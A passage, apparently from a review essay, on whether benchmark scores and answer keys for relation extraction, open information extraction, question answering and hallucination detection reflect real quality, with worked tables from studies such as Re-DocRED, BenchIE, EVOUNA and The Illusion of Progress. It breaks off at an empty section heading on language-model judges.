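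The rule-guided method has the opposite tendency. If an answer says that A is B's spouse, a program uses a rule to infer that B is also A's spouse, and the model can add the second fact. DocRED often lists only one of these facts, so a correct addition counts as an error. Sun suggests checking a key against such rules before using it. This takes little work, but it would find only a small share of the missing facts, since the ten rules for DocRED account for just 6.8% of the facts that Re-DocRED added.

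Sun also trained a smaller model with a reward based largely on its F1 against DocRED's key. Its F1 on DocRED rose by 0.025, but the gain disappeared when the model was scored against Re-DocRED. About a fifth of what the model had learned to leave out was true but missing from DocRED.

Re-DocRED is still incomplete enough to affect results. Sun cites a further expansion from 2026, called Re²-DocRED, and Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Better Confidence Improve a Knowledge-Graph Audit?*, ran into gaps in the list of entities. They had language models find both the entities and the facts in 500 Re-DocRED articles. Between 10% and 19% of the extracted facts involved an entity that they couldn't match to one in the key, so the key couldn't show whether these facts were right. Precision depends heavily on how one counts them:

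| System | Left out | Counted as wrong | Counted as right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, reasoning first | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.41 |

Claude has the highest precision in the first two columns and Qwen in the third. Qwen would overtake Claude if more than about three quarters of both systems' uncheckable facts were correct. That seems unlikely, since only about half of their checkable facts are correct, but someone would have to read the articles to confirm it.

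## Which scores predict how useful extractions are?

Systems can rank differently under two answer keys, as they did under the two DocRED keys. One way to choose between the keys is to use the extracted facts in a downstream task, such as answering questions. If a benchmark's score is a good proxy for usefulness, systems that score higher on it should also do better at that task.

Lamarche and Langlais tested which scores predict usefulness, using seven extractors, four benchmarks and three tasks. In the first task, an extractor produces triples from each of 100 short passages. It gets a point for a passage if any of the triples answers a question about it, such as when the backpack was invented.

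The second task has 50 questions that are more complex, such as which films starred both Julia Roberts and Richard Gere. A program called QUEST joins the triples from ten web documents into a graph and searches it for answers. The score is the mean reciprocal rank, which is the average of 1/r over all questions, where r is the position of the first correct answer in QUEST's list.

The third task is filling a knowledge base. It uses KnowledgeNet, which has more than 7,000 sentences, and the score reflects how many of the annotated facts a system finds.

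| System | Questions about a passage | Complex questions | Knowledge base |
|---|---|---|---|
| MinIE | 0.27 | 0.095 | 0.396 |
| ReVerb | 0.23 | 0.092 | 0.149 |
| ClausIE | 0.18 | 0.089 | 0.026 |
| OpenIE6 | 0.17 | 0.087 | 0.064 |
| M2OIE | 0.17 | 0.090 | 0.014 |
| IMoJIE | 0.17 | too slow to run | too slow to run |
| CompactIE | 0.16 | 0.093 | 0.006 |

They then calculated the correlation between each benchmark's scores and these results. A correlation of 1 means that the two rise together along a straight line, and −1 means that one falls along a straight line as the other rises.

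| Benchmark | Questions about a passage | Complex questions | Knowledge base |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaRB | −0.65 | −0.58 | −0.38 |
| WiRe57 | 0.04 | −0.18 | 0.20 |
| BenchIE | 0.62 | 0.31 | 0.63 |
| BenchIE-FL | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.94 |

BenchIE-FL has the highest correlation with usefulness on every task. CaRB's correlations are all negative, so the systems that did well on CaRB tended to be less useful. Lamarche and Langlais expect the pattern to hold for most tasks.

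### How much can seven systems show?

With so few systems, a large correlation can easily arise by chance. To be significant at the 5% level, its absolute value must exceed about 0.75 with seven systems or 0.81 with six. Only BenchIE-FL's two correlations, both 0.94, meet this threshold. CaRB's results are compatible with no relation between its scores and usefulness, so they don't establish that higher CaRB scores predict less useful extractions.

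The knowledge-base result depends heavily on MinIE, which scored more than 2.5 times as high as the next system. A dummy benchmark that gave MinIE one point and every other system zero would also have a correlation of 0.94 with the knowledge-base scores. On the other two tasks, its correlations would be 0.83 and 0.68, and the 0.68 is higher than BenchIE-FL's 0.50. The high correlations therefore show that BenchIE-FL identifies the best system, but they provide little evidence about whether it ranks the others correctly.

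Even the average length of a system's triples is a fairly good predictor, and it requires no answer key. ReVerb and MinIE write the shortest triples, at 7.5 and 7.9 words, while IMoJIE, OpenIE6 and M2OIE average more than 12. Shorter triples correlate with better results on the three tasks, at 0.75, 0.83 and 0.65, all higher than BenchIE's correlations. Short triples aren't enough, since CompactIE's average only 9.3 words and it came last on the knowledge base task. But BenchIE-FL's annotation rules also favour short triples, which may explain much of its success.

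The tasks have weaknesses of their own:

- The passage questions come from a dataset whose builders used ClausIE to produce the candidate answers. Lamarche and Langlais found many of these answers too long or simply wrong, so they rewrote them in BenchIE's format and scored the systems with BenchIE-FL's matcher. ClausIE's low score suggests that it gained no great advantage from the dataset's origin. But the task and BenchIE-FL now share the same matching rules and much the same idea of a good triple, so some agreement between them is to be expected.
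- On the complex questions, the best and worst systems are only 0.008 apart. If a single correct answer out of 50 moved from first place to second, the score would change by 0.010. This task can't rank the systems.
- A different team annotated KnowledgeNet, which makes the third task the most independent. Its scorer compares only the subject and object, however, and ignores the relation. One sentence mentions a woman's move to New York, and the key records the city as her place of residence. The false triple (she; moved away from; New York) would count as correct.

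QUEST's original scorer also gave credit to wrong answers. QUEST's first answer to the question about Roberts and Gere bundled four items: "a year", "golden globe", "pretty woman" and "jason alexander". The bundle got full marks because it included *Pretty Woman*. Lamarche and Langlais separated the items, which moved the correct one to third place and cut the score for this question from 1 to 0.33. The systems' scores had been about three times as high under the original rule. The scorer for a downstream task can have the same faults as a benchmark's.

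### Choosing a system for a purpose

Pei and colleagues reviewed papers that apply OIE to five purposes and noted which properties the researchers wanted. Researchers wanted high recall for all five purposes, but high precision for only two. One of those two was summarisation, where a program can check a draft summary against triples from the source to catch invented facts.

They then compared seven neural models, four training sets and five benchmarks. They left out BenchIE because they wanted to apply the same scorers to every benchmark. BenchIE's scorer needs a list of wordings for each fact, which the other benchmarks lack, and they considered the other scorers unusable on BenchIE's key. This is a fair reason to leave BenchIE out of a comparison of scorers, but it is less convincing in a guide for users, because running the same systems on BenchIE would have shown whether the advice still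 held. They also left out rule-based systems, although they acknowledge that these are very popular in applications, so their study could not have recommended MinIE or ReVerb.

To test their advice, Pei and colleagues replaced QUEST's extractor with three neural ones. They predicted that the two with higher average recall, CIGL-OIE and OpenIE6, would do better than M2OIE. The table gives the CaRB scores of the versions they trained.

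| Extractor | CaRB precision | CaRB recall | CaRB F1 | Mean reciprocal rank with QUEST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIGL-OIE | 0.584 | 0.479 | 0.526 | 0.111 |
| OpenIE6 | 0.518 | 0.482 | 0.499 | 0.104 |
| M2OIE | 0.609 | 0.458 | 0.523 | 0.094 |

The prediction was right. M2OIE has the highest precision and the lowest recall, and it was the least useful of the three, although its F1 is higher than OpenIE6's. For this task, then, CaRB recall predicted usefulness better than CaRB F1 did. But the margins are tiny. On the 150 questions behind the published rates, CIGL-OIE's first answer was correct nine times and M2OIE's eight times. QUEST's own extractor, a set of rules designed for high recall, beat all three with 12 correct first answers and a mean reciprocal rank of 0.132.

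OpenIE6 and M2OIE are the only systems that both studies ran with QUEST, and the results conflict. OpenIE6 scored higher in Pei and colleagues' study (0.104 against 0.094), while M2OIE scored slightly higher in Lamarche and Langlais's (0.090 against 0.087). The studies used different training data, numbers of questions and scoring rules, any of which could explain such small differences.

Pei and colleagues also had to adapt the triples before QUEST could use them. QUEST connects facts from different sentences only if they name an entity in exactly the same way, so a long object is a dead end. From a triple stating that Hector Elizondo was nominated "for a Golden Globe for his role in Pretty Woman", they made two more:

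- (Hector Elizondo; was nominated; Golden Globe)
- (Hector Elizondo; was nominated; Pretty Woman)

The second makes little sense as a statement, and a careful annotator would reject it, but it is still useful to QUEST because it connects the actor with the film.

### When is a graph accurate enough?

Researchers also use extracted facts to study whole networks, where no single fact matters much. In *Understanding the Effect of Knowledge Graph Extraction Error on Downstream Graph Analyses*, Cai and O'Connor (2025) measured how extraction errors affect such work. They used 15 social registers (printed directories of elite families and their clubs) from Denver, 13 Southern US states and Rhodesia. They paired each of four programs for reading scanned pages with each of seven language models to extract 28 graphs per register, each linking people to their clubs. They compared each graph with a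 hand-checked one, first link by link and then on the measures social scientists use.

The table shows the average error in some of these measures, as a percentage of the true value, for graphs in four ranges of F1.

| Measure | F1 above 0.92 | 0.84 to 0.92 | 0.76 to 0.84 | 0.40 to 0.76 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of clubs per person | 1.4 | 5.5 | 7.7 | 9.2 |
| Average distance between nodes in the main network | 1.2 | 5.0 | 7.4 | 12.5 |
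| Size of the ten largest clubs | 4.1 | 12.4 | 19.3 | 27.7 |
| Share of all pairs of people with a club in common | 5.0 | 15.7 | 25.0 | 42.6 |
| Number of communities (densely connected groups) | 14.0 | 26.9 | 73.4 | 134.0 |
| Number of separate networks | 46.9 | 72.7 | 180.8 | 269.9 |

Cai and O'Connor conclude that most measures are reliable when F1 is above 0.92, with errors generally below 8%. They name the last two rows as exceptions, but there is at least one more, since the error in club size is 15% even in the best graphs when small clubs are included. A sociologist could use a fairly poor graph to find how many clubs the average person joined, but even a very good graph would give a misleading count of the separate circles the elite formed.

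The reason is the kind of error. Cai and O'Connor classified 280 false links from each of three datasets by hand. In Denver, 67% came from small spelling mistakes, which turn one club or person into two. If someone's only club is misspelled, that person and the imaginary club may form a separate network. In Tennessee, the most common error (49%) was picking another name already in the graph, which redirects a link without adding a node.

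Precision and recall count a false membership the same way whether it connects a real person to a real club or adds a misspelled name. The Denver register has 358 people, 248 clubs and 1,352 memberships. An extracted graph with a recall of 0.90 and a precision of 0.80 would have 1,217 true memberships and 304 false ones. If the false ones all connect people and clubs in the register, the graph's density (the share of possible memberships it contains) rises by an eighth. If each one adds a misspelled name, half of them people and half clubs, the density falls by half.

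Cai and O'Connor ran simulations of this kind, matching the precision and recall, and therefore the F1, of the real graphs. In the lowest range of F1, the real graphs underestimated density by 35% on average. Graphs with false links added at random overestimated it by 25%, and graphs with simulated misspellings underestimated it by 66%. The scorer counted whole facts against a carefully checked key, so even a sound score does not show how far the errors will distort a particular analysis.

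The 0.92 threshold shouldn't be applied to other work. The study covers one relation in one kind of book, and OIE systems score far lower on their own benchmarks.

### Which faults can a task tolerate?

A downstream test can show which extractor works best for one task but not which is best in general, because a fault that ruins one task may do no harm in another.

Irrelevant facts are often harmless when a language model answers questions from a graph. *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (2026) reports more than 30,000 such trials. When a model received the facts leading to the answer, F1 differed by only 0.003 depending on whether the other facts were relevant to the question. Leaving out a fact that leads to the answer does much more harm, so recall is the score to use when choosing an extractor for this task.

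*LinearRAG* (2025) attributes the poor results of some graph-based question-answering systems to extraction errors. In its example, an extractor may turn a sentence stating that Einstein did not win the Nobel Prize for his theory of relativity into a false triple stating that he did. A model that relies on this triple will give the wrong reason for the prize. *LinearRAG* avoids the problem by connecting names to the sentences that contain them instead of extracting relations.

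None of Lamarche and Langlais's three tasks would reliably catch such an error. The passage task gives a point for one good triple, however many false ones come with it, and the knowledge-base task counts the facts found. MinIE's success on the knowledge-base task shows that it finds many facts in a usable form, but only 58% of its triples were correct in the human evaluation of CompactIE and its rivals. False entries in a real knowledge base stay there and reach every later user, so someone building one might still prefer a more cautious system.

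Wrong answers in a downstream task don't always come from the extractor, either. *Auditable Financial Knowledge Graphs* (2026) describes a system that correctly answered 123 of 150 questions about financial documents. Its developers sort the failures by cause: facts missing from the graph, unsupported facts in the graph, failure to retrieve the right facts, calculation errors and errors in writing the answer. Only the first two are extraction errors. The developers also propose comparing graph quality with answer accuracy for each document, which would give many more data points than comparing seven systems.

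## Do overlap scores also mislead in question answering and hallucination research?

Overlap scorers for OIE often accept false triples, but the more common error in scoring short answers to questions is rejecting correct ones. In open-domain question answering, a system gets a factual question without a passage to read. For years, the usual scorer for this task was exact match.

### Right answers that exact match rejected

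Two studies from 2023 show that exact match was a poor way to score the language models of the time. Kamalloo, Dziri and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-Domain Question Answering in the Era of Large Language Models*, drew 301 questions at random from NQ-Open, a benchmark of real Google queries, and collected answers from 12 systems. Ten worked from Wikipedia passages. The other two used InstructGPT, an early instruction-following language model, one with 64 example questions and answers in the prompt and one with none.

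Two of the researchers judged the 1,490 different answers. They could use a search engine, but they didn't know which system had produced an answer or whether it was in the answer key. A third person settled their 202 disagreements.

| System | Exact match, % (rank) | Judged correct, % (rank) | Share of rejected answers that people accepted, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| EMDR² | 53.2 (1) | 73.1 (joint 2) | 43 |
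| DPR | 45.9 (10) | 58.8 (12) | 24 |
| InstructGPT with examples | 33.9 (11) | 75.8 (1) | 63 |
| InstructGPT without examples | 12.6 (12) | 71.4 (joint 4) | 67 |

Across all 12 systems, people accepted about 43% of the answers that exact match had rejected. DPR lost the least credit because it copies its answers from Wikipedia passages, so they tend to be short and worded like the answer key. InstructGPT without examples wrote full sentences and lost the most. BLEU's designers had expected chance differences in wording to cancel out, but here they hurt mainly two systems. The rank correlation between exact match and human judgment was only 0.23, where 1 would mean that both ranked the systems in the same order.

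InstructGPT's first place is less certain than its rise from near the bottom, because its lead over EMDR² is 2.7 points, or eight questions out of 301, and could easily be due to chance.

Kamalloo and colleagues also sorted the 493 correct answers that exact match had rejected. About half expressed the same meaning as the key in different words. Another 21% answered questions for which the key listed only some of the many possible answers, and 15% were either more specific or less specific than the key (as with "1960" and "July 4, 1960"). In most of the rest, the question was ambiguous or the key was wrong. One key gave "K'iche" as the largest ethnic group in Mexico, but the right answer is "Mestizos".

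An answer key that accepts more wordings helps here, as it did in BenchIE. Kamalloo and colleagues repeated the test on 444 older questions whose keys are regular expressions, patterns that can match many spellings of an answer. The patterns still rejected some correct answers, but their scores put the five systems other than InstructGPT in the same order as human judgments did.

### When containment accepts the wrong name

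The other 2023 study, by Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Open-QA Evaluation*, is much larger. It produced EVOUNA, a dataset of human verdicts on five systems' answers to 3,020 questions from Natural Questions, the source of NQ-Open, and 1,938 from the quiz dataset TriviaQA. The researchers used exact match for a system that gives short answers and containment match for four language models that reply in sentences. On Natural Questions, the outcomes were:

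| | Right, % | Wrong, % |
|---|---|---|
| Scorer accepts | 57.5 | 1.1 |
| Scorer rejects | 14.7 | 26.8 |

About 35% of the rejected answers were right, and only 2% of the accepted answers were wrong. Containment still missed simple variants, such as "September 8, 2010" when the answer key has "8 September 2010".

Wang and colleagues conclude that lexical matching ranks the systems very differently from people. Their main results show a much smaller effect. On Natural Questions, ChatGPT-3.5 and the short-answer system swap third and fourth place, and on TriviaQA the order doesn't change at all. (A second table in the paper gives different human scores and a bigger reshuffle, but those scores don't fit the precision and recall that the paper reports for the same answers. The scores in the main results do.)

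The few wrong answers that containment accepted usually mentioned the key's answer while denying it or using it for something else. One question in the dataset asks for the first chief minister of West Bengal, and the key is "Prafulla Chandra Ghosh". A system named Bidhan Chandra Roy instead, and the scorer rejected the answer. Now suppose that the system had added a detail:

- "Bidhan Chandra Roy, who succeeded Prafulla Chandra Ghosh, was the first chief minister of West Bengal."

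This constructed answer contains the reference answer, so containment scoring marks it correct, even though the added detail shows that Roy wasn't the first. Such answers were rare in 2023, but a system that writes more will mention more names, so we can't assume the 2% rate applies to other systems.

### How ROUGE came to label hallucinations

If a scorer rejects right answers, a benchmark will understate what systems know. The consequences are worse when researchers use the scorer's verdicts as data for something else, as they have in research on hallucination, the tendency of language models to produce fluent but false statements. A hallucination detector gives each answer a score for how likely it is to be wrong, often by examining the model's probabilities or internal activity. Testing a detector requires thousands of answers with labels, and many researchers have used ROUGE to produce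 them. Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Progress*, tested this practice, which works as follows:

1. Compare the answer with the reference answer using ROUGE-L. This version of ROUGE finds the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. If the series has L words, the answer n and the reference m, then F1 = 2L / (n + m).
2. Label the answer correct if F1 is at least 0.3, and hallucinated otherwise.
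3. Compare the detector's scores with the labels. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen hallucinated answer gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen correct one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect detector gets 1.

The threshold in the second step effectively limits how long a correct answer can be. If an answer contains the whole reference, then L = m, and F1 reaches 0.3 only if n is at most 5.67 × m. A right answer can therefore have no more than five words when the reference has one word, and no more than 11 when it has two. Three of Janiak and colleagues' examples show the kinds of error that result:

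| Reference | Answer | Right? | F1 | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1813 | Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813. | yes | 0.15 | hallucinated |
| Relief | Elevation | yes | 0 | hallucinated |
| 24 episodes | 23 episodes | no | 0.50 | correct |

The second question asks for something a topographic map shows, so either word is correct. The first kind of error, a correct answer that is just too long, was the most common.

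The researchers had three people assess 200 answers that Mistral-7B, a small open model, gave to NQ-Open questions. They compared these assessments with the labels and with the judgments of GPT-4o-mini, which they used as a language-model judge.

| Labels from | Precision | Recall | F1 | Agreement with people (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.401 | 0.957 | 0.565 | 0.142 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.736 | 0.957 | 0.832 | 0.723 |

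Precision here is the share of answers labelled hallucinated that people also considered wrong, and recall is the share of wrong answers that got this label. The published figures fit only one set of counts: 70 of the 200 answers were wrong, and ROUGE labelled 167 as hallucinated, of which 67 were wrong and 100 were right. In Janiak and colleagues' own study, therefore, ROUGE missed three wrong answers and nearly all of its mistakes were false alarms, although they write at one point that it "fails to capture many critical errors".

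The precision of 0.401 is too low as a general estimate, because the researchers deliberately included many answers on which ROUGE and the judge disagreed. In the full dataset, when Mistral answered the NQ-Open questions without examples in its prompt, ROUGE labelled 92% of its answers as hallucinated and the judge only 61%. If the judge was always right, ROUGE's precision was at most 0.66, so at least a third of its hallucination labels were wrong.

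### What happened to the detectors

Janiak and colleagues then tested existing detectors on answers by Mistral and Llama-3.1-8B to questions from three datasets, using both sets of labels. The table shows the results for Mistral on NQ-Open, where the differences were largest. It includes a trivial detector that treats longer answers as more suspicious.

| Detector | What it measures | AUROC, ROUGE labels | AUROC, judge labels |
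|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length | length of the answer | 0.934 | 0.634 |
| eRank | how widely the model's internal representations spread | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| Eigenscore | how much these representations differ when the model answers repeatedly | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Perplexity | how improbable the answer's words are, on average | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | how much repeated answers differ in meaning | 0.836 | 0.729 |
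| Length-normalised entropy | how uncertain repeated answers are, adjusted for length | 0.718 | 0.645 |
| LogDet | the spread of representations within one answer | 0.628 | 0.508 |

The paper's headline figure is a 45.9% fall in perplexity's AUROC, from 0.852 to 0.584. That percentage is the difference divided by the lower score. Dividing by the original score, as is more usual, gives 31%. But guessing at random gives an AUROC of about 0.5, so perplexity's apparent advantage over chance fell from 0.352 to 0.084, a loss of about three quarters.

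The ranking also changed, with answer length dropping from first to fifth and semantic entropy rising from fifth to first. A researcher who chose a detector by its performance on the ROUGE labels would have picked eRank over semantic entropy. Janiak and colleagues had adapted eRank as a new way to detect hallucinations, and they report that it looked promising until they changed the labels.

Their conclusion that performance drops steeply "across all methods" is too strong. With Llama, three of the six published detectors scored higher on average with the judge's labels than with ROUGE's. The gaps also shrank when the prompt included five examples of short answers. Eigenscore's average gap on Mistral's answers, for instance, fell from 0.16 to 0.07. The examples made the answers more like the references, so fewer correct answers fell below the ROUGE threshold because of their length.

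Replacing ROUGE with a newer automatic score wouldn't necessarily help. Janiak and colleagues compared five scores with the judge's labels, and ROUGE was the best at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.88 for Llama and 0.83 for Mistral. BERTScore, which uses embeddings, had AUROCs of 0.77 and 0.73. ROUGE's scores evidently contain useful information, and much of the problem comes from applying a fixed threshold to them.

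### How biased labels flatter a detector

One might expect bad labels to make every detector look worse, yet ROUGE made most of Mistral's detectors look better. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, explain why. Let p be the share of "correct" labels that are right, and q the share of "hallucinated" labels that are right. If the labelling errors have nothing to do with the detector's scores, their formula for the measured AUROC simplifies to

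- measured AUROC − 0.5 = (true AUROC − 0.5) × (p + q − 1)

The last factor is the same for every detector and can't exceed 1. Random labelling errors therefore pull all the scores towards 0.5 without changing their expected order, as long as p + q is greater than 1. They can't raise the score of a detector that is better than chance.

The outcome is different if the labelling errors and the detector depend on the same thing, such as length. Consider four answers, the last of them constructed along with the first, and a detector that treats longer answers as more suspicious:

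| Answer | Reference | Words | Right? | ROUGE label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1813 | 1813 | 1 | yes | correct |
| 23 episodes | 24 episodes | 2 | no | correct |
| Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813. | 1813 | 12 | yes | hallucinated |
| The novel Pride and Prejudice was first published in 1811. | 1813 | 10 | no | hallucinated |

The wrong answer is longer in only two of the four possible pairs of a right and a wrong answer, so the detector's true AUROC is 0.5, no better than chance. But both answers that ROUGE labels hallucinated are longer than both that it labels correct, so the detector gets a perfect AUROC of 1 when scored against ROUGE's labels.

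The same bias probably explains why answer length scored 0.934 on the ROUGE labels for NQ-Open. The judge also makes errors, which may have lowered the other figure, 0.634. If these errors were unrelated to length and as frequent as in the human study, the formula would put the true value at about 0.69, still far below 0.934.

Many detectors are sensitive to length without measuring it directly. One common method uses the probability of the whole answer, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a two-token answer has a probability of 0.81 and a 12-token answer only 0.28, so the method rates the longer answer as less certain even though each of its tokens is just as probable. Santilli and colleagues found a correlation with an absolute value of 0.9 between this measure and length. Janiak and colleagues found correlations above 0.8 between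 Eigenscore and length for both of their models.

A detector can also learn the bias from its training data. Santilli and colleagues trained two simple classifiers to predict from a model's internal activity whether its answer was correct. The scores of the classifier trained on ROUGE labels had an absolute correlation of 0.7 with answer length. The correlation was zero for the classifier trained on labels from a language-model judge.

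To find better labels, Santilli and colleagues had four people assess each of 450 answers from a small Qwen model told to reply in one brief but complete sentence. They then measured how well each labelling rule agreed with each person's assessments.

| Labelling rule | Agreement with people (kappa) |
|---|---|
| ROUGE-L F1 of at least 0.1 | 0.45 to 0.47 |
| ROUGE-L F1 of at least 0.3 | 0.20 to 0.21 |
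| ROUGE-L F1 of at least 0.5 | 0 |
| ROUGE-L recall of 1 | 0.71 to 0.75 |
| AlignScore (a small model trained to check whether texts are consistent) | 0.82 to 0.87 |
| Language-model judge | 0.80 to 0.85 |
| Another person | 0.83 to 0.86 |

Four earlier studies of uncertainty had used the threshold of 0.5. Hardly any of these full-sentence answers reach it, so scoring them this way matches human judgments no better than chance. The threshold may have worked better in the earlier studies if their models gave shorter answers. No single threshold is reliable, because the best one depends on the dataset and answer length.

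A ROUGE-L recall of 1 means that every word of the reference appears in the answer in the right order, which makes it a loose form of containment match. It matches human judgments far better than the F1 rules do because extra words don't lower it. But as with containment match, a model could list several guesses and get credit if one of them is right.

### Is length a real sign of error?

Biased labels only partly explain why length is useful. When Janiak and colleagues gave Mistral five examples and used the judge's labels, the average length of ten answers to the same question had an AUROC of 0.713 across the three datasets. Only semantic entropy did better (0.732), while Eigenscore reached 0.694 and perplexity 0.635. How well length does against other methods depends on the model, since with Llama it scored 0.721 but trailed four of the five more complex methods.

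The two studies seem to disagree about length, however. In Santilli and colleagues' tests, length was the worst of the detectors when a judge supplied the labels. A likely reason is that the prompts differed. Janiak and colleagues asked for answers "as briefly as possible", and Mistral's wrong answers were more than twice as long as its right ones, perhaps because it followed the instruction less closely when its uncertainty was high. Santilli and colleagues asked for a complete sentence, which leaves less room for such a difference in length.

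Another experiment by Janiak and colleagues supports this explanation. When they asked for long answers, right and wrong ones had practically the same average length, so length no longer indicated correctness. Accuracy fell from 70% with concise answers to 60% with long ones. The researchers take this as evidence that length contributes to hallucination, though a longer answer also gives a judge more to object to.

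They also showed that answer length can distort a test even when the facts stay the same. They repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers and measured detection again with ROUGE labels. On NQ-Open, the AUROC rose from 0.852 to 0.935 after one repetition and to 0.964 after four. A new detector should therefore have to outperform a baseline that uses only answer length, on labels that don't depend on length.

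### Do other hallucination metrics agree?

Some metrics are designed to detect hallucinations directly by checking an answer against a source text or a set of accepted answers. In *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested several kinds of these metrics on four datasets of dialogue and question answering. Two came with answers and human labels. For the other two, the researchers generated answers with 37 language models, ranging from 125 million to 70 billion parameters.

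Most metrics agreed with people on some datasets but not others. Critic, a classifier trained on dialogue, scored between 0.74 and 0.83 on three sets of dialogue responses from one benchmark, but 0.49 and 0.53, about chance, on two sets from another. A metric that compares the embeddings of the answer and the source scored 0.83 on one set and 0.43 on another. GPT-4 as a judge had the highest average, 0.74, and was the most consistent. The averages aren't strictly comparable because the researchers measured agreement differently for metrics that give a verdict and those that give a score.

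Two of the metrics, including the one based on embeddings, labelled every response in two of the dialogue sets as hallucinated. Most of those responses were hallucinated, so the two metrics agreed with more accurate ones most of the time, even though they did not distinguish hallucinated responses from the rest. Agreement between metrics is therefore weak evidence that either of them works.

The choice of metric can also affect which models appear to hallucinate. Google's Gemma models often declined to answer. Kulkarni and colleagues found that this gave them low scores for similarity to the source but high scores from Critic and GPT-4, because refusals contain no false claims.

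### Long answers and the facts they leave out

Nainia, Vignes-Lebbe and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond BLEU*, compared automatic scores with human ratings of longer answers about botany and found that high-scoring answers could still contain critical factual errors or leave out important facts. Dropping "not" lowers a ROUGE score as little as it lowers a CaRB score. If the reference is "The berries are not edible", the constructed answer "The berries are edible" has a ROUGE-L F1 of 0.89.

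Researchers who evaluate long answers have mostly moved from measuring overlap to checking facts. They use a language model to split the answer into separate claims, look each one up in Wikipedia or a search engine, and report the share that the evidence supports. This share is the answer's factual precision, and measuring it would catch the claim about the berries. But it doesn't penalize a system for leaving facts out, so the safest way to score 100% is to state only one thing that is certainly true. If an answer has a precision of 0.80, adding a claim with less than an 80% chance of being right lowers the expected score.

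*VERIFACT* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) includes an example of an answer that was accurate but incomplete. The question was why English isn't the official language of the United States even though official documents are in English. Llama-3.1-70B replied that English is the most widely spoken language but that the country has no official language at the federal level. That was true when Meta released the model, though an executive order changed it in March 2025. The answer's precision was 100%, but it didn't explain why the country had no official language, and it covered only 34% of the facts that the researchers had collected for the question.

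Their method, VeriFact, first deals with a problem in how earlier programs split up answers. One answer stated that the price of gold could drop by 20 to 50% if demand for gold jewellery disappeared. An existing program, SAFE, extracted the claim that the price could drop by that much but left out the condition, as also happened with the triple about hydrophobic particles. Four annotators found that 13% of 451 facts extracted by SAFE were incomplete, and about half of these had lost a condition.

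VeriFact adds a step that repairs the extracted claims before checking them against search results. Three language models look for claims that depend on missing context and for connections between sentences, such as causes, that the claims don't cover. A model then rewrites or adds claims. Liu and colleagues compared the verdicts on incomplete claims before and after people had completed them, and about a quarter of the verdicts changed. The number of supported claims fell sharply and the number of contradicted ones rose, so checking incomplete claims makes an answer look more accurate than it is.

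Liu and colleagues built FactRBench to measure what answers leave out. It contains 1,096 questions, each with a list of reference facts, so recall can also be computed. For the 447 questions from Reddit, the facts come from popular answers written by people. The other 649 questions come from FactBench, an existing set of user prompts, and have no human answers. The researchers had four language models answer these questions and kept the claims that VeriFact could confirm.

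They tested 12 models, six of which appear here:

| Model | Precision, % | Recall, FactBench questions, % | Recall, Reddit questions, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.3 | 77.1 | 16.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 83.0 | 70.7 | 17.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 82.8 | 62.8 | 16.9 |
| Mistral-24B | 80.3 | 61.5 | 17.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 80.1 | 69.4 | 15.9 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 76.5 | 68.4 | 13.8 |

Qwen has almost the same precision as GPT-4o but covers far fewer of the facts for the FactBench questions. Claude has lower precision than Qwen but higher recall. A benchmark that reported only precision would not show these differences in recall.

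The size of these gaps is doubtful because GPT-4o, Claude, Llama-3.1-405B and a version of Gemini 1.5 supplied the reference facts for the FactBench questions. These models have the four highest recalls on those questions, and Liu and colleagues warn that the figures may be inflated. On the Reddit questions, where people supplied the facts, GPT-4o's lead over Qwen disappears and Llama-3.1-405B ranks ninth of the 12 models. The recall advantage that Liu and colleagues report for closed models may therefore come largely from how they produced the reference facts.

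The low recall on the Reddit questions may also understate how useful the answers are. Each list combines facts from several people's answers, including asides that only one person thought worth mentioning. An answer that covers 17% of the list may still contain most of what the person asking wanted to know, but recall can't show whether it does, because it counts every fact equally.

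## Do language-model judges catch what word matching misses?

A language-model judge can score extracted triples as well as answers to questions. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Extraction on Semi-Structured Content*, used one to test how well language models extract facts from web pages that hold their information in tables and lists. Their scorer works in three steps:

1. It measures how similar each output triple is to each key triple, character by character.
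2. It pairs output triples with key triples one to one, so that the total similarity is as high as possible.
3. It asks a language model whether the two triples in each pair mean the same.

Precision and recall then count whole triples, and a pair counts as a match if the judge accepts it.

In *Web-Scale Script-Based SCRIBES*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025) use the same method to test models that write extraction programs for websites. They also report a fuzzy score, which adds up the similarities of the pairs instead of using the judge.

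### What the judge repairs

The two scores can disagree about paraphrase and negation. Suppose the key is (the agency; did not approve; the drug). The table gives the character similarity between the key and each of two possible outputs. This is twice the number of characters that the output and the key share in the same order, divided by their combined length.

| Output | Same meaning as the key? | Similarity |
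|---|---|---|
| (the agency; failed to approve; the drug) | yes | 0.89 |
| (the agency; did approve; the drug) | no | 0.94 |

The fuzzy score gives more credit to the reversed claim than to the paraphrase. A competent judge would accept the paraphrase and reject the reversal. It should also accept (Lugo; lives in; Venezuela), the correct rewording that BenchIE counts as an error.

### What the judge never sees

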